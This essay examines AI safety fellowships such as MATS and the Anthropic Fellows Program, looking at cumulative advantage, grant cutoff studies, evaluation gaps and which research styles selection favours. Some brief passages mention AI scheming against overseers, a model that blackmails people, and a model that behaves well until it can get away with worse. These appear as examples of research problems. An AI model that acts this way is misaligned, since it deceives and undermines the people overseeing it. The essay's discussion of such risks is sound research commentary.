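A 10% chance means odds of 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.167, or a 14.3% chance. The other two chances rise to 39.1% and 50%, and the chance of passing all three gates rises to 2.8%. People with ties are therefore more than twice as likely to get the job, even though no single gate favors them very heavily.

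Unequal ability can produce the same result even if ties have no effect. Suppose strong applicants pass the three gates 20%, 45% and 54% of the time, and ordinary applicants 9%, 26% and 34% of the time, whether or not they have ties. Suppose also that half of the people with ties are strong, compared with a tenth of those without, perhaps because strong people are better at finding a mentor early.

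| Group | Fellowship | Paper | Job | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early tie, under either explanation | 10% | 30% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Early tie, if ties help at every gate | 14.3% | 39.1% | 50% | 2.8% |
| Early tie, if only ability matters | 14.5% | 39.1% | 49.9% | 2.8% |

Pass rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the right policy depends on the answer. Hiding applicants' referees from mentors would make the process fairer if ties help at every stage, but it would remove useful evidence of ability if only ability matters.

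### Why longer career records don't help

*Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) proves that following people for many years doesn't solve the problem. Its simplest example starts with an urn containing one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. Black balls are successes, so every success makes the next more likely, and talent plays no role. The chance of success on the first draw is 1/2. After one success, two of the three balls are black, so the chance is 2/3, and after two successes it is 3/4.

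In a second model, success has no effect on anything. Each person has a fixed talent p, which is their chance of succeeding every time, and talents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among people who succeed once, the chance of succeeding again is the average of p² divided by the average of p:

(1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

After two successes, the chance of a third is (1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 3/4. These chances are the same as in the urn, but here they rise because people who have succeeded tend to be the talented ones. Every sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in both models, so no statistical test can distinguish them, however many careers it covers.

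Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Any model in which careers result from fixed talent and luck has an equivalent model in which talent doesn't exist and past results drive later ones. The reverse is also true if the effect of talent can change over time.

They also demonstrate it with real data from an experiment in which people could download any of 48 unfamiliar songs. In one version, participants couldn't see what others had downloaded, so a song's early popularity couldn't have caused its later popularity. An urn model, which assumes that early downloads lead to later ones, still fitted the download figures very well.

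Researchers can prefer one model because it is simpler or makes more plausible assumptions, but career records alone can't prove them right, even if the records include every fellow's papers and jobs. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think the main way to settle the question is through experiments, or situations close to an experiment, where chance decides who gets early success.

### When former fellows choose new fellows

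Early ties can also benefit other people. A fellow who joins a lab may later mentor new fellows, and MATS mentors rank applicants. They can also give references for people they know, which seems to help applicants. None of this would appear in the original fellow's career record.

Neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to publish how many of its mentors are former fellows. The share could be large. If one in 20 of MATS's 631 alumni mentored in a given round, they would make up about a third of its 100 or so mentors. But many alumni finished their fellowship recently and may be too junior to supervise anyone. Comparing published mentor lists with a list of alumni would give a better estimate.

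Former fellows may be good at choosing fellows because they know what the work involves. They give applicants with ties an unfair advantage only if they give those ties more weight than they merit as evidence of ability. Selection is also still quite open to people without ties, since most of the people mentors ranked in summer 2026 had no referee at an AI safety organization.

### People who just missed a research grant

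Research grants come much closer to an experiment. In the Netherlands, recent PhDs can compete for an early-career grant of €250,000. Committees score the proposals, and everyone above a cutoff gets the money. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below. Their scores were nearly the same, so which of them won was largely luck.

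| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The gap in later funding between applicants just above and just below the cutoff grew from about €40,000 per person after four years to €180,000 after eight, not counting the first grant. Applicants in neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list didn't differ significantly in later success, so the grant itself probably caused the gap.

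Better research doesn't seem to explain the winners' later success in getting grants, since Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier grant, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

Some people who narrowly lost also stopped competing. Few had left academia or moved abroad in a way that could explain why they applied less often. The success rate per application was 25% for those below the cutoff and 44% for those above it. If people below the cutoff had applied as often as the winners, the 16-point gap would have shrunk by five to eight points, depending on which success rate one uses. This estimate is approximate, because the people who kept applying may have differed between the two groups.

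Narrowly losing might also help someone's career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for R01s, which are major research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of permanently leaving the agency's grant system. But over the next ten years, the near-miss applicants who persevered published work with substantially higher impact than the narrow winners did. Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that weaker applicants dropping out did not fully explain the difference, and that the setback itself seemed to have improved those who stayed.

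It is hard to rule out that narrow losers later outperform narrow winners only because the weaker losers stop applying. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and half of each group write papers that get 30 citations while the other half write papers that get 10. Sixty winners apply again, an even mix of strong and weak, so they average 20 citations. Only 40 losers apply again, all of them strong, so they average 30 even though losing didn't improve anyone's work.

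Wang, Jones and Wang tried to correct for this by removing the winners with the least impact until equal shares of both groups remained. In the example, that means removing 20 weak winners, which raises the winners' average to 25 but still leaves the losers looking better.

Researchers have since repeated both analyses on 109,624 applications to 14 funding programs, run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers received later funding. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, though a wider statistical model showed a moderate advantage from winning.

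Winning mainly made people more likely to apply again. According to the model, an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Reviewers didn't give earlier winners higher scores. The apparent benefit of losing appeared only among people who applied again after five years. It vanished when the analysis included all the narrow losers, and no funder's data showed it after ten years. Early success in science seems to compound, but by much less than the Dutch figures alone suggest, and there is little reason to think rejection makes people better researchers.

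### What carries over to fellowships

Discouragement probably matters for fellowships too. Someone who concludes from one rejection that they lack ability may leave the field, even though the ratings behind it are noisy. But rejected fellowship applicants can try again sooner than unsuccessful grant applicants, because MATS is moving to three cohorts a year and there are many other programs. People who reapplied to MATS did better than first-time applicants, but as with the grants, that doesn't show that rejection helped them.

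A fellowship might also have a larger effect than a grant. It is meant to teach people to do research, and it lets potential employers watch them work for months. The Dutch grants did neither, yet they improved recipients' later chances without visibly improving their research. If fellows do better than people who just missed a place, part of the difference may come from the credential.

Other programs make a fellowship's effect harder to measure. Suppose a narrowly rejected MATS applicant joins LASR Labs instead and gets a good job. Comparing that person with a MATS fellow shows how much better MATS was than LASR Labs, not how much better it was than having no fellowship. MATS could look useless in this comparison even if both programs helped a great deal.

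### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

Most fellowships reject far more people than they admit, and many keep those applicants' scores and contact details, so they could find out what happened to the people they almost admitted. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs looked for evidence of these outcomes on the public pages of 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

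| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Warnings about method alongside the main figure | 2 |

If a program discussed what would have happened without it, its evidence came from asking participants. The audit covers only what programs publish, so some may have better unpublished evidence. The audit also prompted ML4Good, which runs training camps and wasn't on the list, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good now aims to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

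MATS was among the more open programs. In one of its surveys, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The specialist saw this as a sign of selection, because people that motivated would probably have found another way into the field. That is plausible, but supervisors are scarce, so even motivated people may not find one.

Even a good comparison group wouldn't show whether the field had gained a researcher. Suppose a fellow and a narrowly rejected applicant compete for the same job, and the fellow gets it because of the fellowship. In the comparison, this would count as a success for the program, but if the two were equally good, the lab would have hired just as good a researcher without the program. To find out, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

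### Comparing applicants at the cutoff

The specialist proposed a regression discontinuity design, the method that Bol and colleagues used on the Dutch grants. An analyst would put past applicants in order of their scores and check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. That share should rise gradually with the score, because better applicants tend to do better. A sudden jump at the cutoff would be the effect of getting in:

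effect = expected outcome just above the cutoff − expected outcome just below it

Much of the information is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to fill in a survey. Programs would still need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their applications for this purpose.

The small number of applicants near the cutoff is a serious obstacle. Suppose 50% of the people just below the cutoff end up in safety jobs, compared with 65% of those just above it. A simple comparison would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 63 in each group, the size of MATS's waiting list in summer 2026, it could reliably detect only differences of about 24 percentage points or more. A full discontinuity analysis needs even more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with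 the score. The specialist therefore suggested combining data from several programs.

MATS also has no single cutoff for admission. A rubric selects most of the finalists, and mentors then choose among them. Judging by the lowest-scoring finalists, someone just above the rubric cutoff had perhaps a one-in-eight chance of an offer. If a place at MATS raised the chance of getting a safety job by 15 percentage points, passing the rubric cutoff would raise it by only about two, a difference almost impossible to detect.

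A better approach would be to compare the last people offered a place in each stream with the first people on its waiting list, as long as the analyst combined many streams and cohorts and accounted for anyone admitted from the waiting list later. Mentors may have had good reasons to rank the people with offers higher, so this comparison would be less reliable than one between applicants with nearly identical scores.

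Either way, the result would apply only to people near the cutoff, not to the best participants. An organizer at ML4Good objected that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the program exists mostly for them.

The specialist replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the biggest difference to those who barely get in. Nobody has shown this for AI safety fellowships. An outstanding applicant might have found a job anyway, or might have spent two years on a poor project without a mentor. A cutoff study would help a program decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but it wouldn't help decide whether the program should exist.

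### How MATS responded

MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, and that some placements can be ones that would have happened eventually anyway. It tries to choose the strongest applicants and assumes that those with a better option, such as starting a job immediately, will take it.

That goal is reasonable, and researchers can test whether MATS achieves it. If the program speeds people up by a year, fellows should start their first safety job about a year before similar applicants who were rejected. By the fifth year, the same share of both groups might work in safety, so a study that measured only that year would miss the benefit. Recording when each person started would be better.

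In a MATS alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. Some said their work came out sooner because of MATS, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. The head of Apollo Research told MATS that the organization wouldn't exist without it. A leader of Timaeus, another research group, thought its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. These people know their own plans well, but they can't know who else would have mentored or funded them.

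MATS also said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail. Neither organization has published these investigations, so MATS's funders may know much more than the public does. But outsiders can't check whether the investigations included rejected applicants, and a grantmaker can decide that a program is its best option without precisely measuring the program's effect.

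MATS pointed out two problems with an experiment that randomized admission: its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear after the program. It also doesn't want to weaken even one cohort, because it believes very capable AI may be only a few years away. These are real drawbacks, but looking up what happened to past applicants wouldn't affect any cohort.

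### What alumni think helped them

In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS asked how the program had helped people's careers.

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were the most common single answer, by a narrow margin. In its written summary, however, MATS puts connections and a stronger résumé at the top and claims that alumni named skills less often. That is true only if the résumé, connections and mentor's reference categories are added together, which gives 75 of the 126 answers. This comparison is a little unfair because skills had only one category. The 75 answers may also have come from fewer than 75 people, since only 123 people took the survey and some must have given more than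 one answer.

The answers are consistent with fellowships both teaching people and giving them an advantage with later selectors, but they can't show how much each matters. Alumni may prefer to credit their skills over their contacts. They can also tell whether they have become better at designing experiments, but they rarely find out why an employer chose them. A mentor's private recommendation could have decided it without their knowledge.

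## Which research styles does the selection favor?

Even if fellowships mostly pick people who would have succeeded anyway, they can change the field by picking one kind of researcher more often than another. Some people in AI safety run quick experiments on language models, while others spend months working out what could go wrong with systems nobody has built yet. The route into the labs suits the experimenters better, though not always because the people doing the selecting prefer them.

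### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior people in the field, including lab researchers, funders and heads of organizations, about the talent they needed. It sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments and quickly use the results to design the next ones. Connectors create new research agendas from their own theoretical understanding of the problem, and usually run some experiments to test it. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators who make other people more productive. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

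Lab safety teams wanted experienced iterators most, because they had a long backlog of experiments and needed people who could design and run a series of them without much help. Growing nonprofits with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers even more than iterators. Few organizations wanted to hire connectors. One interviewee said the field had plenty of people with big ideas, many of them not very good, and most small organizations already had a connector in their founder, whose ideas the rest of the staff tested.

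According to someone who worked on the interviews, a typical request was for 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. But existing organizations were describing the staff they needed for their current agendas. A commenter compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organization with an entirely new agenda would need a connector to start it, and it can't be interviewed before it exists.

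A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, objected that the team's most important vacancies were for managers. MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team that most urgently needs a manager can still need many more iterators.

After the interviews, MATS decided to weight its intake towards iterators, partly because they were easier to identify and train. Being easier to identify can give iterators an advantage even when nobody prefers them. Their papers, code and test times are visible in an application, whereas most interviewees thought that recognizing a good connector took several experts and weeks of conversation, which no program can provide for 2,203 applicants.

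### When AI can run the experiments

In late 2025, technical teams told MATS Research that they still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the daily work of running experiments. The write-up's author added in a comment that labs had begun looking for people who combine both types, or at least for iterators with exceptional research taste (judgment about which questions are worth pursuing).

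Suppose a lab has 50 iterators and one connector, and AI tools let each iterator run five times as many experiments. The lab could do its old workload with ten iterators, or it could keep all 50 and run five times as many experiments, which requires someone to think of enough good ones. Ideas become scarcer relative to execution in both cases. This could change again if AI systems also become good at proposing research, but the interviewees evidently expected them to take over execution first.

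### Which mentors get places

MATS largely decides what kinds of research it will support before any fellow applies, because it chooses the mentors first. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS had about 80 places for fellows. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, labs, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more. It also took some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to counter biases it suspected among its advisers.

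Six of the advisers worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decision-making. At least three advisers rated every candidate but one, so most of the ratings for an agent foundations candidate probably came from people in other areas. MATS tried to correct for this by paying special attention to ratings from specialists in neglected fields.

The table gives the results by research area. Oversight and control is about supervising AI models and limiting the damage an untrustworthy one could do. Agency covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and related theory.

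| Area | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |

MATS accepted the smallest share of candidates in interpretability, which is mostly experimental, and accepted agency candidates at close to the overall rate of 44%. A year earlier, 52% of fellows' final presentations had been on interpretability, and MATS had already said it would make the area less dominant. It was training about 60 people at a time in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and worried that backing too many mentors with one style could unintentionally steer the whole field.

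Agency mentors got fewer fellows each than interpretability mentors. At interpretability's ratio of fellows to mentors, agency mentors would have had about 15 fellows in total instead of 10. They may have wanted fewer, since MATS considered how many fellows each mentor wanted as well as the advisers' recommendations.

Competition among prospective mentors has increased since then. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 mentor candidates for a program that had 57 mentors and 98 fellows in the end. For winter 2026, MATS accepted 27% of mentor candidates. Advisers' opinions and MATS's exceptions for unusual research therefore matter more than they did.

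### What each area looks for

Mentors in different areas want different skills, even on the empirical track. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examines how five rubric scores predicted which applicants the mentors in each area ranked in summer 2026. It gives a coefficient for each score, which converts into a change in the odds:

odds multiplier = e^coefficient

A multiplier of 2 means that, with the other four scores unchanged, scoring one standard deviation higher doubles an applicant's odds of a ranking.

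| Score | Interpretability | Dangerous capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors favored applicants strong in mathematics and research, while control and oversight mentors favored software engineering and soft skills. According to the written summary, control and oversight mentors gave mathematics a strongly negative weight, but its coefficient in the table is slightly positive.

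The smaller differences may be due to chance. Mentors ranked only 41 to 60 people in each area, about half of the applicants lacked a complete set of scores, and the analysis gives no margins of error. For instance, evaluation mentors probably don't prefer people with worse soft skills. The multiplier of 3.2 for mathematics in interpretability is less likely to be due to chance.

Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite score that MATS used to choose most of the empirical finalists. Going from the lowest possible mathematics score to the highest adds 0.28 to a composite out of 4, compared with 0.70 for machine learning engineering. A strong mathematician with little engineering experience could therefore have missed the final stage, even though interpretability mentors might have wanted them. MATS can't tell from its data how often this happened, because mentors never considered most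 of the people it cut.

The composite may not match what labs want from experimenters either. Anthropic designed a take-home test for the megastream's shared application. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and test results among 87 applicants who took it. Range restriction may be hiding a stronger link.

An applicant to an earlier cohort had a similar impression of what mentors valued. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, they recall that mentors were most interested in their work on a benchmark and on tests of AI autonomy, and asked little about their survey paper on AI deception. They concluded that machine learning research close to the mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a conceptual paper may not help much with an empirical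 mentor.

### Do the tests measure judgment or agreement?

In summer 2026, MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order of importance, and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The score's AUC was 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among empirical finalists. MATS concludes that most of the score's value comes before the final stage, but the two AUCs are too close to support that.

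A high score could reflect careful thought about AI risk, or it could mean that the applicant has read the same things as the people who wrote the reference ordering. Two applicants might think equally hard about the subject and still disagree about the greatest danger. One might choose scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, while the other might choose people gradually handing over control without noticing. If the reference ordering puts scheming first, the second applicant loses points for a reasonable disagreement.

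The link with mentors' rankings doesn't settle the matter, because MATS chose its mentors with advice from the same research community, and they may share that community's view of the risks. The test could therefore count against potential connectors in particular, since a new agenda often starts with the belief that everyone else has the priorities wrong.

Disagreement didn't rule anyone out, though, and mentors ranked about 17 people from the lowest-scoring fifth. A program for reducing catastrophic risks also has good reason to prefer applicants who take those risks seriously. MATS could test for that more fairly by grading the reasons applicants give for their order.

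The research-taste test is more promising. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and graders sorted them into tiers. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 empirical finalists who took the test, about half of the total.

| Result | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
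| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Cheated by misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The taste test predicted rankings about as well as the composite did for the same people (AUC 0.63 against 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test apparently measures something the composite doesn't. MATS reports that using both raised the AUC to 0.67, though a gain of that size could be due to chance.

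But mentors seem to have known the test results, since they ranked few of the applicants whom MATS had caught cheating, despite their high scores. If mentors also used the other applicants' scores, the AUC partly reflects their trust in the test rather than its accuracy. The cheaters' average score was almost the same as the top tier's, so AI tools can apparently write answers that pass for excellent taste. However, MATS may have looked harder for cheating among high scorers, which would have raised the cheaters' average.

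Any test of research taste partly rewards agreement with experienced researchers' current views, because nobody knows for years which research directions were worthwhile. A better check would be to see whether high scorers later choose projects that other people build on. MATS had no mentor ratings for summer 2026 when it produced the analysis in May, so it couldn't yet compare scores on either test with fellows' work.

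### Four months to a public result

Lab fellowships leave less room for non-empirical research. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic asked for an empirical project "aligned with our research priorities", with a public result in four months. Mentors offered projects in areas such as interpretability, oversight and building deliberately misaligned models to study. Applicants had to be fluent in Python. A philosopher or mathematician who met that requirement could apply, but would still have to run experiments. Anthropic's new Conceptual Reasoning fellowship is open to a wider range of people but adds less variety in research agendas, since its fellows mainly build tests and training environments for Claude.

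A short deadline also affects which experiments a fellow chooses. With invented numbers, suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a paper worth 1 unit to the field, and an ambitious project has a 10% chance of producing one worth 20. On average the ambitious project is worth 2 units and the safe one 0.8. Now suppose that half of the fellows with a paper get a safety job, compared with a fifth of those without one. The fellow's chance of a job is

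safe project: 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 20% = 44%

ambitious project: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 20% = 23%

The ambitious project is better for the field, but it almost halves the fellow's chance of a job. If an ambitious success were worth only 5 units, the safe project would be better for both the field and the fellow. Much of the disagreement over fellowships is about how valuable those rare successes are.

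MATS fellows have responded to this pressure. In winter 2023–24, unlike the previous summer, fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle by the end of the program. MATS took this as a sign that they had focused more deliberately on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. It presented this as progress, which it probably was for the fellows.

One MATS mentor has described the same incentive as a problem. Even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily recognize. This mentor once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking, produced only some blog posts, and believed the time led to deeper work later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to do the same. MATS evidently allows this, but those fellows may leave with less to show an employer.

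### How fellows compare with the field

MATS has changed its categories too often to show a clear trend. Interpretability made up 52% of presentations in winter 2023–24 and 23% of fellows a year later, though the two measures aren't quite the same. By summer 2026, a single "Empirical" track covered most areas of experimental work. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 empirical streams for winter 2027, about 60% of the total, and six theory streams, four of which are also listed as empirical.

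The best available comparison for the winter 2024–25 fellows is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that AI safety organizations had the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff in 2025. The table leaves out MATS's governance fellows. For the wider field, its "theory" category combines agent foundations, other theoretical work, value learning and research on multiple AI agents.

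| Area | MATS technical fellows, winter 2024–25 | Technical staff in the field, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 18 (26%) | 122 (20%) |
| Evaluations | 17 (25%) | 100 (16%) |
| Theory | 10 (14%) | 26 (4%) |
| Control, oversight and other technical work | 24 (35%) | 372 (60%) |

Theory had a much larger share of MATS fellows than of jobs in the field, which is hard to reconcile with the view that MATS itself screens theorists out. Theorists seem to face stiffer competition afterwards, when they look for jobs. A single cohort had ten theory fellows, while the whole field had 26 theory positions, most of them already filled. In interpretability, there were 18 fellows and 122 positions.

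These estimates are rough. The analysis puts each organization in one category, so it counts all of Anthropic's estimated 40 safety staff as interpretability researchers. It lists Apart Research twice and misses many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. It probably also misses theorists who work alone on grants. Even if it missed nobody in other areas, it would need to have missed about 70 of these theorists for theory's share of the field to match its share of MATS fellows.

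### Filtering or applicants' own choices?

Of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 76% selected the Empirical track. They received 85% of the offers, compared with about 76% if MATS had drawn names at random. Applicants could select several tracks, so the last row of the table overlaps with the others. The rates come from MATS's counts for each stage.

| Applicants who | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Received an offer | Offers per ranked applicant |
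|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Empirical | 1,683 | 147 (8.7%) | 107 (6.4%) | 73% |
| Didn't select Empirical | 520 | 42 (8.1%) | 19 (3.7%) | 45% |
| Selected Theory | 687 | 75 (10.9%) | 36 (5.2%) | 48% |

Mentors ranked applicants who hadn't selected Empirical nearly as often as those who had. The groups differed more at the last step, where fewer than half of the ranked applicants who hadn't selected Empirical got an offer. Mentors ranked applicants who selected Theory more often than those who selected Empirical, but the Theory applicants were less likely to get an offer.

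This could mean that MATS had fewer places for non-empirical work, or that mentors in those areas ranked more people than they had room for. According to MATS, half of the streams that ranked at least five applicants ranked seven or fewer, but one ranked 24. A long list raises the share of applicants who are ranked but doesn't add places. Either way, these applicants were limited more by the number of places than by mentors' opinion of them.

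However, the selection also affects applicants' choices. People can see which streams are open and what past fellows have published, and those who want to do something else may not apply. One newcomer with no coding background wrote that they had struggled to find mentors who would let them simply think about intelligence, and that they had felt unsure about applying. MATS's figures don't include people who decide not to apply.

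In 2024, MATS thought it was attracting too many inexperienced connectors for the jobs available. Some of them may since have switched to experimental work because they saw that the jobs were there, and in the application data they would look the same as people who had always wanted to do experiments.

### The dispute over tractable work

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in a 2024 postmortem that most of the field had ended up working on the wrong things. He compared researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, they choose problems they can make progress on and avoid the hard ones that human survival may depend on.

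In his explanation, someone who spends a year on a very hard problem may have no results, while someone with an easier problem has results that attract funding and newcomers. This doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Suppose a field starts out evenly split, and in each generation the people on easier problems train twice as many successors as the others. After three generations they make up 89% of the field. This would happen whether or not their work was the most useful, so cumulative advantage can apply to a style of research as well as to a person.

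Fellowships meet most of the conditions for reinforcing labs' existing research agendas. Labs with money and senior staff supervise fellows on the labs' own agendas, and some of those fellows go on to supervise others. MATS countered this in its choice of mentors by deliberately limiting the most popular area and giving places to unusual research. A lab has less reason to do that in its own fellowship.

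Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, has a different objection. He distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers understand, from illegible ones, which they overlook or find too obscure. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an unsolved legible problem, so solving it may bring the release forward and leave less time for the illegible problems.

Fellows who have to follow a lab's research priorities will mostly work on problems the lab already understands. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that blackmails people, but never consider whether the model's advice slowly distorts what people value. A fellow who stops the blackmail would help the company release the model sooner, with the distortion still there.

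Dai's argument depends on companies waiting. If competition would make them release the model anyway, stopping the blackmail makes the release safer without making it happen sooner. Dai also values making illegible problems legible, and experiments are good at that. Before Anthropic's fellows showed that a model could pass on its preferences through lists of numbers, few executives would have worried about it.

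Defenders of empirical work point out that experiments reveal researchers' mistakes. In its 2024 interviews, MATS found that many connectors had built detailed theories of AI risk that no evidence could yet correct. Someone can spend years on such a theory without discovering a mistake that an experiment would have exposed quickly. Anthropic likewise sees AI research as an empirical science, much like physics and biology.

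People who aren't geniuses can also do plenty of useful work. Someone who worked on the 2024 interviews compared AI safety to a period in physics when, as Paul Dirac remarked, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. If the comparison holds, many competent iterators could achieve more than a few brilliant theorists.

This reply is strongest if future dangerous systems resemble today's models closely enough for the important failures to appear early. Researchers can then study milder versions of those failures while mistakes still do little harm. But a model might behave well only until it is capable enough to get away with something worse. Experiments on weaker models would then be falsely reassuring, and researchers would need theory to know which results to trust. The disagreement is therefore more about how AI will fail than about whether experiments are good science.

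Some of the criticism concerns shallow work rather than experiments. The mentor who chose fellows for their willingness to think found most of the projects at a MATS poster session shallow, and wanted people determined to understand how intelligence works, whether in the abstract or inside neural networks. An iterator could do that, but probably not in a single fellowship with a paper due at the end.

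The growth of empirical work may also reflect a real change in what research is useful. A decade ago, researchers had no general-purpose AI models on which to test ideas about deception or oversight, but now a beginner can run such tests on a modest budget. Nobody appears to have compared how quickly junior researchers moved to experiments with how quickly people who don't need a fellowship or a lab job, such as tenured professors, did. If both groups moved equally quickly, career pressure is probably not the main cause.

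The research styles that are useful may soon change again. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and stays for a 6-to-12-month extension will be looking for a job between about October 2027 and April 2028. Most of the technical organizations interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to have become more valuable by around then.

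## What would make entry depend less on early ties?

A lab that hires people its staff have already supervised saves time and takes fewer risks. The losses fall mostly outside the lab, on able people whom nobody in the field knows and on approaches that no current mentor works on. Labs therefore have little reason to change how they hire, so change would have to come mainly from fellowships, funders and new employers. These groups could score applicants centrally before mentors choose, give employers a standard evaluation of every fellow, draw lots among borderline applicants, or pay for more supervised places outside the labs.

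### Central review

In MATS's seventh and eighth cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review in the ninth cohort and moved to it fully in the tenth, in summer 2026. A mentor with a hundred applications to read may well start with the names they recognize, but under a rubric, applicants get the same points for the same experience whether or not a mentor knows them. The rubric also saved mentors about 200 hours of reading, assuming ten minutes for each of the 1,187 applications it cut.

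MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows, out of 10, before and after the first step towards central review.

| Cohort | Who reviewed applications | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Each stream | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | Each stream | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | Each stream | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | Streams, with some central review | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

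MATS concludes that the change brought no visible improvement, but the ninth cohort has the highest average and the largest share of high ratings. Judging by the spread of the ratings, chance would rarely produce the gap between the eighth and ninth cohorts, but it could easily produce the one between the seventh and ninth. The ninth cohort's mentors may also have rated more generously. At most, the table is weak evidence that partial central review helped a little. MATS had no ratings for the tenth cohort when it did the analysis.

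The share of successful applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization is a more direct measure of whether ties mattered less, which ratings can't show. It was 37% (32 of 86) among the ninth-cohort fellows in MATS's referee comparison and 26% (49 of 189) among the applicants whom mentors ranked for the tenth cohort. One would expect such a drop if central review helped people without contacts. But the second group includes the waiting list, and the number of applicants grew by about 70% between the two cohorts, so the pool may have contained more outsiders.

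Central review helps outsiders less if insiders can bypass it, as eight of one mentor's trainees did at MATS in summer 2026. MATS could close such routes or open them to everyone, as it did with the route for high scorers on the coding test.

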